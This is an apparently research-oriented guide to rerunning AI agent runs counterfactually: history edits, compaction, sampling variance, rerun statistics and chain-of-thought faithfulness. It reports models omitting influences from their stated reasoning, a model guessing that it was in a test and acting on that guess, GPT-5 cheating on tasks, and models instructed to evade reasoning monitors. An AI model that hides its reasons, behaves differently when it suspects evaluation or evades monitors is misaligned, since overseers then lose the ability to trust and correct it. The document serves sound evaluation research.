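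In one run, a worker handling a late delivery finished after 44 steps, but its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine diagnosers rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and the worker then succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five with the original e-mail. Three diagnosers had the worker look up an order again at step 34, and it then succeeded in one or three out of five, compared with none without the change. The last diagnoser changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the worker then failed in all five continuations. It had succeeded in three out of five with its own refund amount, so this correction scored −60.

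Both step 34 and step 43 were good places to intervene, but the scores don't show which of them, if either, was where the run first went wrong. Canale and Soulis make the same point with a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. An operator can repair the run either by making the worker read the policy or by correcting the amount. The worker in the programming example might likewise produce a good patch once someone forces it to write a test, even if its original mistake was to misread the bug report. An effective repair shows that the run could still have been saved at that point, which may be enough for someone who wants to prevent such failures. Showing that a departure from the plan caused the failure requires a rerun that removes the departure itself.

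One small model produced 41 of the 62 failures, all in one simulated business, so the share that changing one action can repair may be quite different for other models or settings.

### Four ways to edit a history

For questions about plans, editing the context is usually the most useful intervention, because the plan reaches the worker as text in its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit. An operator can correct an error in the history, such as a file name that the worker misread at step 4. She can keep the words but attribute them to a different source. She can replace part of the history with filler of the same length, which separates the effect of the text's content from the effect of its length. Or she can insert something new, such as an error, an outdated value or a summary.

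Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems between the model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. A sentence such as "no test is needed here" may therefore affect the worker differently depending on whether it appears in the orchestrator's message or the worker's own notes.

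*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used replacement text of the same length to explain a decline in cooperation. Copies of a model played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt showed them the moves from a set number of past rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. One small model cooperated in 92.1 percent of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw the last two rounds, and in 20.6 percent when it saw the last 80. A longer history adds text to the prompt and also keeps old betrayals visible for longer, so either could explain the decline.

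To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, Pakhomov and Nijkamp kept the history at 80 rounds in a game about trust and replaced 78 of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and in one it rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. Because the length did not change, length alone cannot explain the collapse. But the replacement both removed records of betrayal and added records of cooperation, and the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. A test using filler that recorded no moves would help to separate their effects.

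Many harnesses automatically replace part of an agent's history with a summary, a step called compaction. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured its effect on an agent working with simulated apps in AppWorld. At 590 points where compaction had occurred, they rebuilt the state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the full recent history or a new summary in its place. The reruns with the full history served as the placebo. With the summary, the agent's first action failed with an error 10.8 more times per 100 reruns. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's reanalysis of the data found about half an extra failed or repeated action per rerun by the fifth action.

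Min and colleagues also compared which action the agent would choose next, without carrying it out. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

If an agent opens a file with probability 0.6 and edits with probability 0.4 under one history, and the probabilities are swapped under another, the distance is 0.2. After a correction for sampling noise, the average distance from the agent's behavior with its full history was 0.149 when the context contained an older summary followed by the recent steps in full, 0.233 when an updated summary covered those steps, and 0.289 when the context left them out. The updated summary preserved only part of the influence of recent events. If an orchestrator corrects the plan shortly before compaction, the worker may then behave partly as if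 the correction had never arrived.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that most compactions made the agent do a little extra work, but that severe harm was concentrated in a small number of them. An average over hundreds of compactions can therefore hide the few that do severe harm, and an operator who tests one compaction and finds no effect has learned little about the others.

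### Restating the plan to the worker

Now suppose that the operator has run the procedure on the worker at step 9. All numbers in this example are invented. The worker reproduces the bug before its first edit in 10 of 50 placebo reruns and in 35 of 50 reruns with the plan restated. The difference is 50 percentage points, and an approximate 95 percent interval is

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.50 ± 0.17

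or about 33 to 67 points. This is good evidence of dependence. At this point in this job, whether the worker writes a test first depends on whether someone has just restated the plan.

The reminder's effect doesn't show that the original plan had any influence, because both groups had the plan in their history. To test the plan's influence, the operator has to delete it from the history. If the worker then reproduced the bug in 8 of 50 reruns, compared with 10 of 50 with the plan in place, the estimated effect would be 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −11 to 19. The original wording would have had little or no detectable effect by step 9, even though the worker still responded strongly to a reminder.

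The reminder also adds both a message and a plan, and any interruption might make the worker pause before editing. The experiment in *From Plan to Action* that repeated the plan every five steps did not rule this out. Here the operator can test for it by replacing the reminder with a filler message of the same length, such as one about code formatting. If 12 of 50 workers reproduced the bug after that message, 46 of the 50 percentage points of difference would be due to the plan's content.

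The rates also leave some doubt about whether the reminder would have changed the recorded run. Suppose the true rates of writing the test are 20 percent without the reminder and 70 percent with it. The reminder would then change the outcome for between 62.5 percent (50/80) and 87.5 percent (70/80) of the cases in which the worker would skip the test without it. The lower figure applies if the reminder never causes the worker to skip a test it would otherwise have written. To narrow the range, the operator would need to run both versions with the same random numbers, which Shah notes is hard to arrange once their texts differ.

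The result doesn't show the worker's reasons. The restated plan may have reminded the worker of an instruction it had forgotten, or the worker may have taken the repetition as a sign that the user cared about this step. Either would raise the rate of testing, and in either case the worker might write only that reproducing bugs is good practice. The comparison also doesn't show why the recorded worker skipped the test, although the worker wrote in its report that it did so because the bug's cause was obvious.

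The operator can learn more by changing another possible cause of the decision. Suppose the test tool's definition contains the warning about a slow test suite. She deletes the warning, leaves the plan alone, and finds that the worker now reproduces the bug in 30 of 50 reruns instead of 10. The warning therefore affected the decision, and the report was at best incomplete because it left the warning out. The obviousness of the bug may still have contributed. To test whether the worker's written reasoning played any part, she would also have to alter or resample that reasoning.

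### Histories that the system would never meet

An edit can create a situation that could not arise in normal work. If the operator inserts a message saying that the worker ran a reproduction test, but doesn't change the files, the worker will look for a test that does not exist. The operator would then count its confusion as an effect of the message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn of this problem when someone corrects an error in the history after the error has damaged the environment. The rerun then measures only the effect of what the agent reads, in an environment that the corrected history could not have produced.

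Damage to an agent's environment can greatly affect its later work. In *ChainSWE*, programming agents repaired a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each repair began from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5 percent when it began from the code left by earlier repairs. To measure the full effect of an early error, the operator has to restart the run from a point before the error or change both the history and the files.

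Editing the worker's own earlier words carries a further risk, because the model may treat the edited words as someone else's. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted invented answers to harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, into a model's past turns or at the start of its reply. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted the text. Depending on the method, it correctly said yes in 9 to 35 percent of cases where the text opposed its usual preference, and it never said that its own words had been inserted.

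In 28 percent of cases with an invented past turn, the model also drifted back toward its usual answer without identifying the insertion. It recognized the insertion but went along with it in only 4 percent. An operator who gives the worker a false record of having decided to write a test might therefore see little effect and wrongly conclude that earlier decisions do not influence later ones.

Restoring a run can also leave traces. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation software inserted hidden formatting tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. However, models that only had to continue a conversation almost never remarked on replaced turns. Placebo reruns protect against such traces if both groups are reloaded in the same way, but they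 do not protect against oddities in the edit itself. Editing the orchestrator's message or a tool's result is therefore safer than editing the worker's own text. Where that is impossible, the operator can sample the worker repeatedly until it produces a suitable sentence, and use that.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that someone is testing it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript receives a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models reached 0.76 to 0.89, and among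 the closed models the newest from each company did best.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The figures also depend on the choice of transcripts. The identity of the model that wrote the examples of real use accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference.

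Noticing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, examined episodes with hazardous tasks and visible reasoning. In their reasoning, models mentioned a possible test in 19 percent of the episodes where they responded once and in 6 percent of those where they controlled the robot step by step. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the "correct" behavior might be to refuse, but that the test probably called for carrying out the instruction, which it then did. *SayDo* finds that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, but its figures do not rule one out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it mentioned a possible test and in 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have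 prompted both suspicion and care.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews other recent work with similar results. In its account, Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, the statement has little effect on their behavior, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Evaluators still take test recognition seriously. The paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

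How much suspicion harms a counterfactual rerun depends on whether it is equal in the two groups. If the restored worker is equally suspicious with and without the restated plan, the comparison is still fair, though it describes a suspicious worker. If suspicion makes the worker write a test nearly every time, both rates would approach 100 percent and the comparison would no longer show the plan's effect. An edit that itself arouses suspicion is a more serious problem. A plan that suddenly reappears at step 9 may look like a prompt from an examiner, and some of the 50 points would then come from that impression.

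The operator can check for both by comparing the placebo reruns with ordinary workers on similar bugs. If ordinary workers reproduce the bug far more or less often than 20 percent of the time, restoration or suspicion may be changing how the rerun workers behave. To find out whether the edit looks suspicious, she can show the two histories to separate copies of the model and ask each copy whether its history comes from a test. She should do this outside the reruns she counts, because the question could itself raise suspicion.

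## How sampling variance limits what reruns show

In the example at step 9, the worker reproduced the bug in 10 of the 50 placebo reruns, although all 50 started from the same state with the same instructions. Any comparison between sets of reruns has to allow for this variation. Part of it comes from random choices built into the software, and the rest comes from rounding errors, which remain even when an operator turns the random choices off.

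### Random choices and rounding errors

A program called the sampler randomly chooses each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference like this can change which one the sampler picks.

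*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the changes in the order of addition to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. With a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits one request's numbers among several cores and then combines their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. A user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Engineers often blame cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

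To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

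Hardware matters as well as batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors change a model's responses. The reasoning models it tested were especially sensitive, because an early rounding difference can redirect a long chain of thought.

Operators who need exact repetition are best off running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Shah observed that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Hosted models are not guaranteed to do this by default, and some no longer accept a temperature setting. Shah's tool reports how often a replayed model repeats its recorded actions, and operators who use a hosted model should measure this rate before relying on its replays. They should also alternate placebo and altered reruns, because uneven server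 load between the two sets could also make their results differ.

### How a small difference grows

Even a very reliable worker seldom repeats a long run exactly. If each step repeats with probability 0.99, given that all the earlier steps did, the probability that 100 steps all repeat is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To repeat the whole run nine times out of ten, the worker would need a probability of about 0.999 at each step.

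In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on SWE-bench Verified and looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature of 1.0, and only slightly later, at token 56, at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling.

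In one task, an agent had to change how Django, a web framework, divides lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens. The agent then wrote that it would search for the relevant class in one run and that it would check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and fixed the bug.

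Success rates were no steadier at temperature 0. Two passes through the benchmark with the same settings could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. The variation also appeared with Devstral-2, which Bjarnason and colleagues ran through its maker's hosted service. Lowering the temperature can also change the behavior an operator wants to study. With the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the bugs at temperature 1.0 but 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Reruns should therefore use the temperature of the original run, even if another setting would make them more alike.

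### How consistently agents act

Runs with different wording may still follow the same steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an e-mail and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so the models caused all the variation. Fewer than 5 percent of final answers matched exactly, but the agents usually called the same tools in the same order.

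Yagubyan scored the similarity of two tool sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one worker searches, opens a file, tests and edits, and another swaps the last two steps, two substitutions are needed and the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Similarity averaged 0.87 in the experiment, with 0.89 for clearly specified tasks and 0.79 for deliberately vague ones. The arguments that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less, at 0.69, although this score also falls whenever two runs call different tools at the same step.

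When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time. Yagubyan suggests monitoring those steps to catch most divergence with little effort. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so the result has little bearing on a worker that takes forty steps.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions by searching and reading documents. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 2.3 different sequences of actions on average, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. Models were right on 82 to 87 percent of questions where they used at most two sequences, and on 41 to 65 percent where they used four or more. Hard questions account for some of this gap, because they cause both errors and inconsistency.

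However, agreement among reruns does not guarantee good behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted consistently on 61 percent of the questions it got wrong. A worker may likewise skip the reproduction test in all fifty reruns. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may differ in consistency. A model's best score can also hide how much its results vary. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work with business software, an Opus and a Qwen model both reached a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's scores varied so much that its best was not reproducible.

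### Checking plan effects against repeated runs

Variation of this size can look like the effect of a plan. In their study of plan compliance, Liu and colleagues ran every agent three times under the standard plan and called a task stable if the agent solved it in all three runs or in none. They then re-examined the bugs that agents had solved only without the plan.

| Model | Stable tasks, of 497 | Solved only without the plan, all tasks | Solved only without the plan, stable tasks |
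|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 401 | 34 | 4 |
| Devstral-small | 308 | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 323 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 287 | 11 | 7 |

GPT-5 mini had the most stable tasks, but 30 of its 34 apparent gains disappeared in repeated runs. Without those runs, a reader might have concluded that the plan had prevented the model from fixing all 34 bugs.

Some of the 31 remaining cases may also be due to chance. Suppose an agent solves a certain bug 20 percent of the time, with or without the plan. The probability that it fails three times with the plan and then succeeds once without it is 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 10 percent. Among 100 such bugs, about ten would look as if removing the plan had helped. Stability over three runs is also a rough measure. An agent that solves a bug 90 percent of the time has a 27 percent chance of a mixed record, which would exclude that bug from the stable set.

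Stability here refers to how consistently the agent solved the bug, not how consistently it followed the plan. Average compliance was nearly the same on the stable tasks as on the full set, which suggests that unstable tasks did not distort the averages. But an agent could solve the same bug in three runs and reproduce it first in only one. To learn how consistently an agent follows a plan, researchers would have to compare the phases across its repeated runs.

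### How many reruns a comparison needs

Suppose that the worker follows the plan in 8 of 10 reruns. The approximate formula in the previous section gives a 95 percent interval from 55 to 105 percent, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval, which Shah uses for failure rates, works better with few reruns. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* reruns, with *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

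If a worker follows its plan in 8 of 10 reruns, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its true rate of following the plan is about 49 to 94 percent, so it might follow the plan nearly always or only half the time. If it follows the plan in 80 of 100 reruns, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

Comparing two plans takes more reruns, because both rates are uncertain. If the worker follows one plan in 8 of 10 reruns and another in 6 of 10, the difference is weak evidence. Even if the plans had the same effect, 14 successes in 20 reruns would split at least this unevenly about 63 percent of the time. To plan a better comparison, the operator chooses the smallest difference she wants to detect and calculates the number of reruns for each plan:

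*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called its power.

| True rates under the two plans | Reruns needed for each plan |
|---|---|
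| 20% and 70% | 15 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 70% and 80% | About 290 |
| 16% and 20% | About 1,450 |

The first and last rows correspond to the two invented experiments at step 9. Fifty reruns were more than enough to detect the effect of restating the plan, but far too few to detect a 4-percentage-point effect from deleting it. The deletion experiment therefore could not show that the original wording had no influence.

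Sampling variance also limits comparisons of agents on whole benchmarks. Assuming the median variation they observed, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 complete passes through its 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

More reruns from step 9 also make the result more precise only for that moment and that bug. Agents find some bugs reliably easier than others. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of bugs on a single attempt and 15.5 percent on all of five attempts. If every bug had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.5 percent on all five. Reruns on one bug therefore tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.5, ten reruns on each of 20 bugs give about as much information about the average bug as single runs on 36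 different bugs:

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

An operator who wants to make a general claim about how a worker treats its plans should usually test the worker on more bugs rather than rerun it on the same ones. Running both plans on each bug largely cancels out differences in difficulty between bugs.

### What would have happened in this run

With enough reruns, an operator can measure a tendency as precisely as she likes, but she still won't know whether restating the plan would have changed the one run she recorded. As the previous section showed, the rates at step 9 only put the chance that it would have between 62.5 and 87.5 percent.

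Researchers can run the original and altered text with the same random numbers, a technique called common random numbers. Any difference between the two outputs then comes from the altered text, not from new draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses this technique to compare two models by giving their samplers the same noise at each token.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, apply it to changes in a single model's output. They use Gumbel-max sampling, in which the sampler draws a random number *U* for each possible token from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability *D* and takes the token with the highest total:

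token = argmax (log *D* + *U*)

The sampler uses random numbers to pick each token with exactly its assigned probability. To show what would have happened after a change, it recomputes the probabilities and reuses the old random numbers. In one illustration, a model writes that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it thanks the user for asking. With the old numbers, it writes that purple is the color of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original answer.

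Suppose the worker chooses between two tokens, "edit" and "test", and the random numbers in the recorded run were 0.5 for "edit" and 0.2 for "test". Each token's total is its random number plus the natural log of its probability, and the worker picks the token with the higher total. Without the reminder, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the totals are 0.28 and −1.41, so the worker edits. With the reminder, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 and the totals are −0.70 and −0.16, so it would have tested. If the number for "edit" had been 1.5, the worker would have edited either way. Over all possible draws, the reminder changes the choice in 62.5 percent of the runs in which the worker edited without it, the lowest share that these probabilities allow.

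A different sampler gives a different answer. Suppose it lists the options from most to least probable and draws one number between 0 and 1. Without the reminder, it picks "edit" for any number below 0.8. With the reminder, "test" comes first, and the sampler picks it for any number below 0.7. If the sampler uses the same number with and without the reminder, the reminder switches the choice to "test" in 87.5 percent of the runs in which the worker would otherwise have edited. The worker still tests 20 percent of the time without the reminder and 70 percent with it, so no number of ordinary reruns could distinguish the two samplers.

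Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and choose Gumbel-max sampling because it has counterfactual stability, meaning that a token the sampler picked stays picked unless the change makes some other token relatively more likely. This assumption is reasonable, but reruns cannot confirm it. If the pipeline used a Gumbel-max sampler and saved its random state, the operator can compute what the pipeline would have done. If she doesn't know how a hosted model's sampler works, part of her answer is an assumption.

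Sharing random numbers can also make an ordinary comparison more efficient. In the two-token example, it reduces the variance of the estimated difference by about a third, so the operator needs about a third fewer reruns. The benefit shrinks once the two versions diverge. If the reminded worker writes a longer sentence, the random number that determined a file name in the recorded run may determine a comma in the new one.

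Reusing random numbers can mislead when a token's meaning depends on its context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The operator asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 means facing the animal. The token-based method makes "2" more likely because the agent picked it before, so it predicts a reckless choice even though the agent had been cautious.

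Pona and colleagues instead classify the action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous. They infer which class the agent would have chosen in the new situation, then pick an action from that class. For the worker, the classes could be testing before the edit and editing without a test. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works with hosted models, and its predictions average out to the rates that ordinary reruns would give. In their experiments, its predictions preserved the meaning of the original action more consistently than token-based predictions did. But the method is designed to preserve that meaning, so this result does not show that it correctly predicts what a particular run would have done.

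## Written reasoning and unrecorded computation

Reruns from step 9 can show that restating the plan, or deleting a warning about slow tests, changes what the worker does. The log may also contain the worker's explanation. Before its edit, the worker wrote that the cause was obvious, that a test would add nothing, and that it would edit the file now. If this chain of thought is faithful, one log is enough to learn why the worker left its plan, and the operator doesn't need a hundred reruns. Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness by exposing a model to an influence they control and checking whether its chain of thought mentions that influence.

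### Influences that models leave out

Young (2026) summarizes the early work in *Lie to Me*. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion could change models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. That year, Lanham and colleagues shortened chains of thought, reworded them and added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably by task.

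Chen and colleagues ran the test more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA collections. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion and a tag that appeared to reveal the answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of candor. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

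Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds that added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7 percent of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. As a check, Young used a program that accepted any chain of thought containing a matching keyword, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to three other models.

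| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

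The two methods differ most on the expert's opinion. If a chain of thought mentions the professor but then says the answer was reached independently, the keyword program would count it as an acknowledgment and the judge would not. The method also affects the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the keyword program and seventh under the judge. Under both methods, DeepSeek-R1 scored far above the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible changes to the hosted model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the hints and scoring rule used to measure it.

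Chance may explain some of the changed answers. Young compared one run with a hint to one run without it, on hosted models, which can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. With the claim about an earlier answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers changed, or 11 percent. If chance alone moved 2 percent of answers to the hinted option, it would account for nearly a fifth of those changes. In those cases there would be no influence to acknowledge, so the true acknowledgment rate for this hint may be higher than 35.5 percent.

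By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in 87.5 percent of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An operator who reads only a worker's report, perhaps because the provider withholds the reasoning, can therefore miss influences that the worker recorded in its reasoning.

Whether a model mentions an influence also depends on what the influence is. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) finds that the way a cue reaches the model also matters. A plan from an orchestrator is meant to help, so a worker may often follow one without mentioning it.

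Models can give unfaithful explanations even when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

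An operator can run a hint test on a worker. In the invented example at step 9, the worker skipped the reproduction test in 40 of 50 reruns when the test tool's definition warned of a slow suite, and in 20 of 50 without the warning. If these are the true rates, the warning led to at least half of the 40 skips. If the operator then reads the chains of thought from those 40 reruns and only 5 mention the warning, the worker skipped the test partly because of the warning, without writing that down, in at least 15 of them, although she can't tell which 15.

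### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since an explanation can leave something out without being false. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, and a chain of thought has to compress it into a single sequence of text, so some loss is unavoidable. On multi-step questions, many of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also greatly increased how often they mentioned the hint.

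The objection is partly right. A worker that writes "the cause is plain" may be giving one of its two reasons, but the one it omits, that the tests run slowly, may better predict what it will do on an obscure bug. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model at all, and estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning treat it this way.

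### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without mentioning it in its reasoning, because a model that reads "the answer is B" can write "B" without working anything out. But a model computes only a limited amount before it writes each token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes its chain of thought part of the computation.

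In August 2025, the research nonprofit METR tested this idea by giving models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review detected many cases in which the model had cheated on its tasks.

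These results concern *monitorability*, which means that a reader can detect a behavior of interest from the reasoning. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought may be wrong about why a worker tampered with a test and still reveal that it did.

The worker may need several steps of deduction to find the cause of a bug, and the log will probably show most of them. Skipping the reproduction test takes no deduction, so the worker can do it without writing down the reason. The chain of thought is therefore likely to be better evidence of how the worker diagnosed the bug than of why it departed from its plan. Departures that require some deduction, such as reordering the steps so that two workers don't edit the same file, should be easier to explain from the log.

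Developers could lose even the limited evidence that written reasoning provides. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that reading the chain of thought is a valuable but "fragile" check on AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary worker that has no instruction to hide anything. OpenAI also concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

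A model's design may matter as well as its training. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can compute more before they write anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about competitors, who might take the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

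### Replacing a stated reason

An operator who has the raw reasoning text can test whether a sentence in it affected the action. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, describe a method for this. They keep a chain of thought up to a chosen sentence, let the model write that sentence and everything after it again, and repeat this 100 times. They compare the outcomes with those of 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. Many of the new sentences merely reword the old one, so the comparison uses only those with a clearly different meaning. The importance of sentence *S*ᵢ is

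importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*[P(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ P(*A*)]

where *A* is the outcome with the original sentence, *A*′ is the outcome with a replacement *T*ᵢ, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*))

Suppose the worker edits without a test in 90 percent of continuations that keep the sentence "a test would add nothing" and in 60 percent of those that replace it. The importance of the sentence is

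0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

If the worker still edited without a test in 88 percent of the continuations with a replacement, the importance would be only about 0.002.

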